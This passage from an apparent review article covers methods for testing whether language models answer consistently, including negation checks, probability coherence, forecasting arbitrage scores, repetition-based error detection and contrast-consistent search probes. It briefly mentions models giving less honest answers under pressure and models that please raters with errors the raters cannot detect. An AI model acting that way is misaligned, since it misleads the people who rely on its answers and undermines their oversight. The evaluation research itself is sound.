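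Another solution is to let the model leave a matter open. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to ask whether a model could verify a claim and another to ask whether it could refute it. Doing neither is a legitimate result. For example, one model could not verify the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people had reached America much earlier, and could not refute it, because the date is right from a European point of view. Doing both is a contradiction, and the larger models in the test did so about 30% of the time. They did neither about 11% of the time.

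Results varied widely between developers. With one of the prompts, on short factual questions, the GPT models contradicted themselves in 59% of cases and almost never judged a claim to be neither true nor false. The Claude models contradicted themselves in about 20% of cases and judged the claim neither true nor false in about 30%. A forced choice between "true" and "false" would have hidden this difference. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the rates are out of date.

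### Choosing a negation

An examiner can negate a statement by inserting "not", by calling it false or incorrect, or by listing the remaining alternatives. These negations are logically equivalent, but models often answer them differently. To compare the first two forms, Hasan and colleagues asked each model 2,400 questions that begin "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that", and 2,400 that begin "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that".

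| Model | Scored correct with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Scored correct with "not correct" or "not valid" | Share of "yes" answers, "incorrect" wording and "not" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% and 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% and 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% and 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% and 58.3% |
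| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% and 17.1% |

The questions with "not" can be leading questions: someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" often wants agreement, and "yes" then means that it is correct. Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity but score the answers by the literal reading. If the questions are instead read as leading questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is right about 82% of the time, Opus 4.7 about 79% and Gemma 4 12B about 86%. These figures are close to the models' scores on the unambiguous questions, so the models probably followed the inferences about equally well in both cases and read the "not" questions as many English speakers would. A negation check with this wording would count many consistent answers as contradictions.

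"Does it not follow that...?" causes the same problem. The average score on it was 29%, against 49% to 58% for the benchmark's four other standard negated wordings. It is hard to predict which questions a model will take as leading. "Is it not probable that...?" could also be read as a request for agreement, yet the models answered it almost as well as "Is it false that...?". It is safer to put the negation inside the statement and a neutral question in front of it, as Li and colleagues did with "Is it true that the label is not X?".

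Double negatives may also cause false contradictions. Li and colleagues asked models whether passages from medical papers supported answering a research question with yes, no or maybe. They renamed these labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid questions such as "is the label not no?". But "not negative" is still a double negative, and so is "not contradiction", which appeared in another part of their test. When they repeated the analysis without the labels "negative" and "contradiction", the incoherence of Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities went up, so double negatives did not explain it.

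A claim can be negated without negative words by listing all the alternatives. If exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, "the label is Y or Z" is the negation of "the label is X". An examiner can ask about both this version and the one with "not" to find out whether the word "not" is causing the inconsistent answers.

### Asking and repeating

Each question needs its own conversation because a chat model can read its earlier answers and make the next one agree with them. The second answer would then show whether the model can agree with an answer it can already see. Li and colleagues tested whether this mattered for Jev, which accepts several questions in one request. When they sent related questions together in shuffled order, the average incoherence was 0.064, the same as with separate requests. The result may not hold for models that write their answers one after another.

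The examiner also has to decide what to do with replies that are neither "yes" nor "no". DeepSeek-R1 7B gave no usable verdict on 61.5% of Hasan and colleagues' prompts. Hasan and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, which is reasonable for a test of accuracy. In a consistency test, it makes more sense to report refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't contradict anything, and dropping refusals without saying so could make a model that often refuses look consistent. The examiner can also force an answer, as Hasan and colleagues did when they restricted Qwen3 4B to "yes" or "no" after finding that up to 96% of its replies didn't follow the required format.

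If the model answers in free text, a person or a program has to turn each answer into a verdict. Ren and colleagues used a second language model for this in their honesty benchmark. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the resulting final classifications agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. Errors at that rate could easily make consistent answers look contradictory or hide real contradictions.

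Some systems correct a model's answers before reporting them. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and uses a program called a solver to reverse the ones that conflict with others. If such a system's output is consistent, the consistency may come from the solver rather than the model.

Repeating the questions shows how much of the incoherence is random variation. Suppose an examiner asks about a claim and its negation twice, and the two probabilities add up to 1.08 the first time and 1.05 the second. Because the questions were identical, the difference of 0.03 is random. The difference between two equally noisy numbers varies √2 times as much as either number, so Li and colleagues divide it by √2, which gives 0.021 here. The average of this value over all pairs estimates how far from 1 a coherent model's sums would be with the same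 random variation. This calculation gave the figure of 0.013 for Jev.

### Scoring the answers

The basic score for verdicts is the share of pairs that receive opposite verdicts. It also helps to count pairs where the model accepts both statements separately from pairs where it rejects both, because random errors tend to produce some of each, while a leaning towards one answer produces mostly one kind. With a probability above 0.5 counted as acceptance, Jev accepted both statements in 31 pairs and rejected both in one. Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities showed the opposite pattern, with both statements accepted in 4 pairs and both rejected in 196.

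This leaning is called answer bias, and it can occur without negation. On Hasan and colleagues' affirmative questions, Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones, because it said "yes" to nearly everything. Its accuracy over all the questions was still 54.8%. To detect this bias, Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower figure. Unlike a consistency check, this requires an answer key. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675. Some of the doubtful questions described above lower these scores, but the affirmative questions alone give a similar result, with 10 models above 0.5.

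Most consistency checks can't detect a bias towards one answer. A model that answers "true" to everything passes every check on conjunction, disjunction, entailment and paraphrase, as does a model that answers "false" to everything. For example, judging p, q and "p and q" all true involves no contradiction. Both models fail every negation check, so a set of checks that leaves out negation can give a perfect score to a model whose answers don't depend on the questions.

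When the answers are probabilities, Li and colleagues add the two and subtract 1. They then average the results across pairs, both with and without their signs. If one pair adds up to 1.2 and another to 0.8, the average is 0 with signs and 0.2 without. Jev averaged +0.054 with signs and 0.064 without, so most of its incoherence was a steady excess of "yes". The probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated in writing also averaged +0.054 with signs, but 0.122 without, so their errors were much less uniform.

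Confidence can distort the comparison between models. If a model gives one statement 0.99 and its negation anything from 0 to 0.02, the two probabilities sum to within 0.01 of 1. A model that usually gives extreme probabilities will therefore look coherent as long as its two verdicts are opposite. To control for this, Li and colleagues also compared Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on the 253 pairs where the two models' probabilities for the claim differed by no more than 0.10. On these pairs, Jev's probabilities missed a sum of 1 by 0.028, and Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities missed it by 0.257. The gap between the models was as large as before, so a difference in confidence does not explain it.

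### Ten questions about one text

Li and colleagues' test, which uses a full set of linked questions, has 160 items. In 100 of them, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The other 60 are the medical questions. The instructions define the three labels and state that exactly one applies.

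For each of the three labels, "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", the model gives the probability that the label applies, that it does not apply, and that one of the other two applies. After these nine questions, the model also answers a tenth, which is which label applies. The answers can be checked against each other even when people disagree about the label. For example, for one pair of sentences about screening for substance abuse, 60 of 100 human annotators chose "contradiction", 37 chose "neutral" and 3 chose "entailment".

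The laws of probability require several relations between the ten answers. The table gives the average distance from each relation, using Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities.

| Relation | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| P(not X) = P(Y or Z) | 0.060 | 0.106 |
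| P(X) is the same in the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The first row alone would make Jev look better than it is. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. The average total was 1.14, so treating the probabilities as shares of a whole would overcount by 14%.

The set of questions also shows the source of a bias, again without an answer key. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so a coherent model's probabilities for each item must average 1/3 across the three labels and 2/3 across their negations.

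| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, next-word | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's answers to the questions with "not" are almost exactly right on average, and its excess of "yes" comes from the plain questions. Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities are too low for all three kinds of question. They are lowest relative to the coherent average for "Y or Z", which contains no negative word, so the model seems to have general trouble with statements that cover everything except one label. Part of the shortfall may come from the readout, because the model often gave considerable probability to words other than "yes" and "no" after these questions. When Li and colleagues kept only the clear answers,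 P(X) + P(Y or Z) still differed from 1 by 0.278.

The models also differed in where their probabilities were inconsistent. Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation missed a sum of 1 by 0.142 when the claim's probability was near 0.5, but by 0.018 when it was near 0 or 1. Sending the uncertain cases to a person would remove most of Jev's inconsistency. This would not work for Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities, which missed by 0.272 even in the most confident group. For the label "entailment", for instance, the claim received 0.11 on average and its negation 0.42, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1.

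The probabilities Qwen3.8-27B stated in writing were more like verdicts. Of its 960 stated answers, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair with one of each adds up to exactly 1, but a pair with two answers of 0.95 exceeds 1 by 0.90. As a result, the stated probabilities missed 1 by more than 0.1 in only 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev's, but those misses were much larger.

Jev's remaining incoherence may have little to do with negation. Its answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its 0.064 miss on the negation check. A general sensitivity to wording could therefore explain much of that miss.

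### Negated questions that ask for a name

Another kind of test uses open questions instead of asking for a verdict. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the first answer was correct, Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Llama 3.1 8B in 71%.

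On average across the six open models, more confident answers were more likely to be repeated, though the strength of this pattern varied. Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside Gemma 3 12B and found that negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favourite alternative of the same type, such as another city. When the model avoided repeating itself, the weight that one retrieval component put on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% in the plain question to 9% in the negated one. When the model repeated itself, the weight fell only from 38% to 17%. Negation weakens retrieval in both cases, but the effect can be too small to overcome a strongly supported answer.

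These percentages are not rates of contradiction in truth judgements, because Yoon and colleagues didn't ask models to judge statements such as "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". Taken literally, answering "Madrid" to both questions implies that Madrid is and isn't the capital. But the negated question is odd, with thousands of correct answers, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. A model that repeats "Madrid" might still correctly reject the statement that Madrid is not the capital.

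Their scoring also counts any different answer as a change, whether or not it is correct. For example, if the question asks who did not influence a scientist's work, a model that names a second person who did influence it still counts as having changed its answer.

A training experiment supports the distinction between handling a negated question and knowing the facts. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to move further away from its original answer when a question is negated. On questions like those used in training, the share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97%, while accuracy on the questions without negation barely changed, from 21.9% to 22.1%. Some contradictions in negation checks are therefore probably failures to process the negation, and are weak evidence about whether the model has the fact right.

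### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Fact-checking often involves claims with several parts. Ghosh and colleagues studied such claims in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2025), the source of the albatross contradiction. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that models often answered inconsistently when queries contained negation, conjunction or disjunction.

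Conjunction and disjunction are looser checks than negation when a model gives probabilities, but they are just as strict when it gives true-or-false verdicts, because its verdicts on the parts determine what its verdict on the whole statement should be.

Hasan and colleagues' benchmark includes conjunctions with "probably". If it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both be at the party, then it is probable that Savir will be there, and likewise Ashwin. GPT-5.4-mini accepted this inference 23% of the time for the person named first and 66% for the person named second. The order of the names doesn't affect the logic, so this is a clear inconsistency. Most models did much better, and for 25 of the 29 the two rates differed by no more than about 10 percentage points.

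The reverse inference is invalid because two things can each be probable when their conjunction isn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when the prompts were about two people at one party, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation. Somebody who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so if the presentation is probable, doing both is probable too. Hasan and colleagues treat the two versions as logically the same, and the form of the inference is invalid in both, but a model that uses what it knows about events has a good reason to accept the second. A test of logic alone needs statements where neither implies the other.

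### Why the results differ

The two sets of figures for Qwen3.8-27B show that part of the difference comes from the readout. Reasoning also matters, and most of the results are for models that answer immediately. Li and colleagues turned off Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning, and Hasan and colleagues did the same for every model where this was possible. A model that can work through a double negative before answering may do better. Gu and Chen's results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this depends on the logic involved, since more reasoning greatly improved its score on nested negations but lowered its score on "all" and "some".

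A single model's results also vary with the task. Jev's probabilities missed a sum of 1 by 0.080 on the sentence pairs and by 0.036 on the medical questions. Li and colleagues cite another test, in which Jev sorted texts by topic and its probabilities missed by 0.016, no more than when the tester only reworded a question. Vrabcová and colleagues also found models more robust to negation when the text was longer and more explicit. These tasks supply the relevant text, whereas questions about capitals and albatrosses depend on what the model learned in training.

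Larger models tend to be more consistent about remembered facts. Ren and colleagues found that they passed the belief checks in the honesty benchmark more often. This may be partly because they know more, since a model that doesn't know a fact may guess differently each time it is asked. The checks also include three direct questions about the same fact, so a model can do better on them by repeating its answers more reliably, without getting better at logic. Greater consistency did not bring greater honesty. As the computing power used in training increased, accuracy rose strongly, but honesty under pressure tended to fall.

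The best result for a recent model comes from a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), which Li and colleagues cite. It found that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. Hasan and colleagues note that the study asked for numerical ratings in a single prompt format. They did not test GPT-5, but the related GPT-5.4-mini scored below 0.5 on their measure of answer bias when it answered "yes" or "no" to questions in several wordings. The two results are compatible because the models, answer formats and questions differ. A company whose software acts on yes-or-no answers would have to test the model it uses, with its own wording and settings.

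## Are inconsistent answers wrong more often?

Inconsistent answers are, on average, wrong more often than consistent ones, as researchers usually find when they know the right answers. This is enough to make a consistency check useful for flagging single answers for a second look. Using it to rank models also requires that the more consistent model be the more accurate one. Using it to certify an error rate requires knowing how many of the consistent answers are wrong, which takes an answer key.

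### Chess, forecasts and bail

For their chess test, Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Nobody can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but rotating or mirroring a board can't change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and altered boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

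Some of the rare failures were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White now had a chance to checkmate. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many continuations, it became both stronger and more consistent, with large inconsistencies 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Across engines of different designs, however, stronger engines were not necessarily more consistent.

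In the forecasting test, GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated the negation rule on 52.6% of question pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. A harder check used Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A if B) × P(B) equal P(B if A) × P(A). GPT-4 did little better than GPT-3.5-turbo on this check, with strong violations in 58.8% of cases compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again with their criminal records changed. In 78 cases the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. This 5% rate is low, probably because each case had only a few features and the model could apply a simple rule. Such a rule can produce consistent decisions that are still legally wrong.

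These tests found real errors but could not show how many errors they missed.

### Direct and derived probabilities

Potash measured both consistency and accuracy by writing questions whose exact answers can be calculated. In one, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees each source's track record. It isn't told which kind of source the Vigoum Gazette is, so this is a hidden variable that it has to infer. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

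0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The residual is the difference in log-odds between the model's direct answer, P(X), and the probability D that follows from its separate answers about the parts:

r = ln[P(X) / (1 − P(X))] − ln[D / (1 − D)].

If a model's direct answer is 0.40 and the probability calculated from its parts is 0.307, the residual r is the difference between their log-odds, −0.405 − (−0.814), or about 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. Potash measures error on the same log-odds scale, as the distance between the direct answer and the true probability.

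The table gives the results for seven models. The average residuals are averages of absolute values. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares the ranking of the answers by residual with their ranking by error. The last two columns compare answers that have small residuals with answers that have large ones.

| Model | Average residual | Correlation of residual and error | Average error, residual up to 0.1 | Average error, residual above 0.5 (number of cases out of 130) |
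|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model. The average error on incoherent answers was 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error on coherent ones, although the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are based on two and four cases, respectively.

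Part of this relation is automatic. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two answers can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth:

|r| ≤ (error of the direct answer) + (error of the derived answer).

A residual of 0.5 therefore guarantees that at least one of the two answers is off by 0.25 or more. A small residual doesn't show that either answer is accurate, since both can share a mistake. The correlations suggest that the models often made different mistakes by the two routes, which is necessary for a consistency check to detect them.

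The mix of questions may also raise the correlations. Some questions state every probability, while others use only words such as "usually". Across all models, the direct answers were off by 0.09 on average when the question gave numbers and by 0.69 when it gave only words. The residuals were also generally larger on the questions without numbers. An examiner can see that these questions are vague without running any check, and the error on them depends partly on the number a model assigns to words such as "usually".

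A large residual is useful for flagging answers to check, but it doesn't show whether the direct or the derived answer is better. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was incoherent, its derived answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, compared with only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all the questions, the derived answer beat the direct one 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing every direct answer with a derived one would not have helped much.

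### Unstable answers and lasting contradictions

A model can have a large residual because its answers change with the wording or because they conflict however the question is worded. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that...?" and "How likely is it that...?". Suppose the three residuals for one question are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. They average zero, so the answers vary with the wording but show no consistent contradiction. Residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 average 0.4, so the contradiction persists across wordings.

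Averaging three residuals leaves a third of the noise variance. To correct for this, Potash squares each question's average residual, averages the squares over all questions and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings. The persistent residual is the square root of the result.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, and varied about equally with the wording. But GLM's persistent residual was 0.11, with a 95% interval that includes zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Asking GLM several times and averaging would probably remove much of its inconsistency, whereas Gemini's answers would still contradict each other. The intervals are wide because there were only 83 comparisons per model.

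The lasting contradictions mostly varied in size and direction from question to question, so a fixed correction would not remove them. Longer reasoning did not help either. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 reasoning tokens per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, yet GPT-6.1 Sol had the smaller average residual. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, answers with more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent.

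### Strong models pass the simple checks

Potash also checked whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and whether the probabilities of all the hidden variable's states do. For every model, the median deviation from 1 was at most 0.02. A median can hide some large deviations, but a typical check of this kind would have made all seven models look nearly perfect, even though their average residuals on the harder check differed by a factor of about 4.5. The worst results came from claims with several linked parts and only verbal evidence, where Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average residual of 0.80.

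The models also did well on questions about causes, with one exception. This was a question about what fraction of 300 batteries, listed in a table and drawn from two production lines, would keep their capacity if all of them received slow charging. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the success rate among the batteries that had received slow charging. Most of those came from the line that does better with slow charging, so the figure is too high. In its other answers, the model gave every part of the calculation correctly, and combining them gives the right answer, 0.605.

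*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the study behind the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, found a similar ceiling among forecasters, with most models scoring excellently on its consistency checks. These checks compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of one event. For instance, the probability that bitcoin ends the year above $220,000 can't exceed the probability that it ends above $200,000.

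A negation check can still expose a weak model or a bad readout, as the tests by Li and colleagues and by Gu and Chen did. But once nearly every pair passes, a pass is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of claims and contradicts itself on 2% of them. Even if all the contradictions involve claims it got wrong, 80% of its wrong answers still pass, so a right answer is at most 1.25 times (1/0.8) as likely to pass as a wrong one.

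### Ranking forecasters

Forecasts can show whether more consistent models are also more accurate, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the events happened after the tested models' training data ended.

Their arbitrage score treats a model's probabilities as prices that a trader can move. If the trader moves a price from a to b, the profit is ln(b/a) if the statement turns out true and ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] if it turns out false. The score is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If a model gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the trader does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about 0.01 in either case. For a claim p and its negation, the general formula is

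score = −2 ln[√(P(p) × (1 − P(not-p))) + √((1 − P(p)) × P(not-p))].

The score is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of its negation checks.

They then compared each forecaster's average arbitrage score with its Brier score, which measures the squared error of its forecasts. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

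| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(p) + P(not-p) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same probability for a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(p and q) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(p) × P(q if p) = P(p and q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the fourth row was the best single guide on the website questions and a strong one on the news questions. To pass it, a model must give three probabilities that fit together, such as the chance that a party wins an election, the chance that it raises taxes if it wins, and the chance of both. The negation check was a fair guide on one set of questions but no guide on the other. These results fit Potash's finding that checks with several steps distinguish better between models.

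The evidence for ranking forecasters by consistency is still limited. Paleka and colleagues tested at most 15 forecasters, several of them the same model with different prompts, so even a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so an ordinary exam might rank them just as well. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. The combined consistency score correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49, and needed no answer key.

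### Does repairing the answers make them more accurate?

Making a forecaster more consistent can make it less accurate, even if consistent forecasters are more accurate in general. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the probability of an event and of its negation, then replaced the first answer with the trader's best price. One round of this cut the average negation score from 0.036 to 0.012, and further rounds cut it to 0.004. But the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.204 after the first round and was still 0.201 after the fourth. The adjusted forecasts also did worse on the conditional check, where the average score rose from 0.062 to 0.131.

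Two other repairs did a little better. Averaging over paraphrases lowered the Brier score to about 0.175, and a repair based on related evidence lowered it to about 0.172. But combining the negation and paraphrase repairs raised the score to 0.202 after four rounds. Paleka and colleagues conclude that making forecasts consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees only that the total penalty for all the statements will fall. The Brier scores here cover only the original question, whose forecast can get worse while the total penalty falls, as in the trick coin example. That will happen if the model's answers to the negated questions are worse than its answers to the original ones, which is probably what went wrong with GPT-4o-mini.

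A similar repair has worked on logic problems. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method for problems where a conclusion can be true, false or unknown given the premises. The method requires the answers for a conclusion and its negation to be consistent, and asks extra questions about what the premises imply. It improved accuracy for both models tested, though the extra questions may account for some of the gain. The type of error probably matters too, because the premises of a logic problem contain everything needed to correct a mistake, while a second question about the future gives a forecaster no new information.

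### Errors that survive repetition

Many users check a model by asking the same question several times. This tests repeatability rather than logical consistency, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using 100 trivia questions and keeping 99. They compared one answer from each of two models with three more answers from the same model. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and all three repeats agreed with the wrong answer in four of them. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors, and all three repeats agreed in two.

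These are very small numbers, but Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same kind of error on a larger scale. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose. Those models are now old, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, repeating a question will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

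Comparing a model's answer with a second model's can reveal more errors than asking the same model again. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

An examiner can also make a repeated question a harder test by changing its context. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they wrote that an artist might release an EP in any year. They took 30 answers with an added sentence and 30 without, and scored how much the answers changed.

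Wu and colleagues measured how well this score separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. Averaged over 16 models, the score reached 0.92 on simple arithmetic problems and 0.82 on hard factual questions, but only 0.60 on high-school statistics. Plain repetition reached 0.86, 0.79 and 0.58 on the same three sets, so the added context helped only a little. In statistics, they found a cluster of questions that models consistently got wrong, which suggests shared misconceptions.

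Checks that change the logic of the question may catch some errors that repetition misses, since a model that always gives the same wrong name could still contradict itself when asked about the negation. Zhang and colleagues found consistently wrong answers in finance, so these checks won't catch all such errors.

### From a flag to an error rate

A score can be good at flagging errors but poor at estimating how many there are. On the hard factual questions, the share of agreeing answers under plain repetition ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time. But as an estimate of the chance that an answer was right, that share was off by 39 percentage points on average. The score by Wu and colleagues was off by 17 points on the same questions and by 34 points in statistics.

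Some errors can remain even if a user accepts only unanimous answers. On the trivia questions, DeepSeek Flash gave 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones, an error rate of 9.1%. Four of the wrong answers were unanimous, so even if all 90 right answers were too, 4 of the 94 accepted answers, or 4.3%, would have been wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives an error rate of at least 2.2% after filtering, compared with 8.1% before. Filtering could therefore have been worthwhile, but a user could not have calculated these rates without the answer key that Meyer and colleagues had.

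Meyer and colleagues had to correct the answer key after checking every apparent error by hand. The automatic marking had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. They also dropped one question because it was too disputed. Such mistakes have little effect when two models are compared on the same questions, but they can double a small error rate.

An error rate also applies only to questions like those in the sample. When Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to find chess positions that Leela rated inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many severe failures as in randomly generated positions. A user whose questions resemble the difficult cases, or an opponent who looks for them, will encounter far more errors than a random test suggests.

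## Can a model's internal activations supply the consistency check?

A model's activations can supply a second set of truth judgements, which an examiner can check for consistency as they would written answers. Researchers have also tried using consistency to find the judgements inside the model without any labelled examples. This worked on some early tests, but many features other than truth satisfy the same consistency rule, and a probe can find one of those instead. The later probes described below handle negation better, but they are all trained on statements or answers that people have marked as right or wrong.

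A model can have the information it needs and still give a wrong answer. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. In either case, its activations might still differ between true and false statements.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to pass negation checks. It needs a list of yes-or-no questions but no answers, and it has five steps:

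1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is right.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word, so subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
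4. Fit a probe that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement lies along it, the higher the output.
5. Adjust the weights until the two outputs for each pair are as consistent and as confident as possible.

To illustrate step 3, suppose one activation averages 5 in the "Yes" versions and 1 in the "No" versions. Subtracting these averages turns a "Yes" value of 5.3 into 0.3 and a "No" value of 0.8 into −0.2. This removes the average effect of the last word, in the hope that the main remaining difference within a pair is that one version is true and the other false.

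Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" version and p⁻ for its output on the "No" version. Step 5 minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second measures confidence by squaring the smaller output, which is zero only if the probe gives at least one version zero probability of being true.

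| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The first two rows show why the method needs both terms. A probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement if there were no confidence term, or by outputting 0 for every statement if there were no consistency term.

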